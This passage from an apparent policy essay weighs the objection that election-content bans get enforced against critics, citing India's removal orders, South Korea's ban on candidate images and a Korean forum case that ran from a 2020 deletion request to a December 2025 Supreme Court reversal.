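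A second objection is that officials will enforce such laws against their critics. India's removal orders have often protected people in power, and South Korea's ban exposes ordinary voters to prison for an image that supports a candidate. South Korean politicians also complain that the ban takes a cheap tool away from candidates with little money. An independent election commission reduces the risk of enforcement against critics but doesn't remove it, because posts are deleted within days, years before an appeal is decided. In April 2020, two days before a parliamentary election, a regional branch of the Korean commission asked the operator of a women's online forum to delete three posts about the election under an older rule on insulting speech. The operator lost in the Daejeon High Court in 2023. The Supreme Court overturned that judgment and sent the case back in December 2025, more than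 five years after the election (대법원, 2025).
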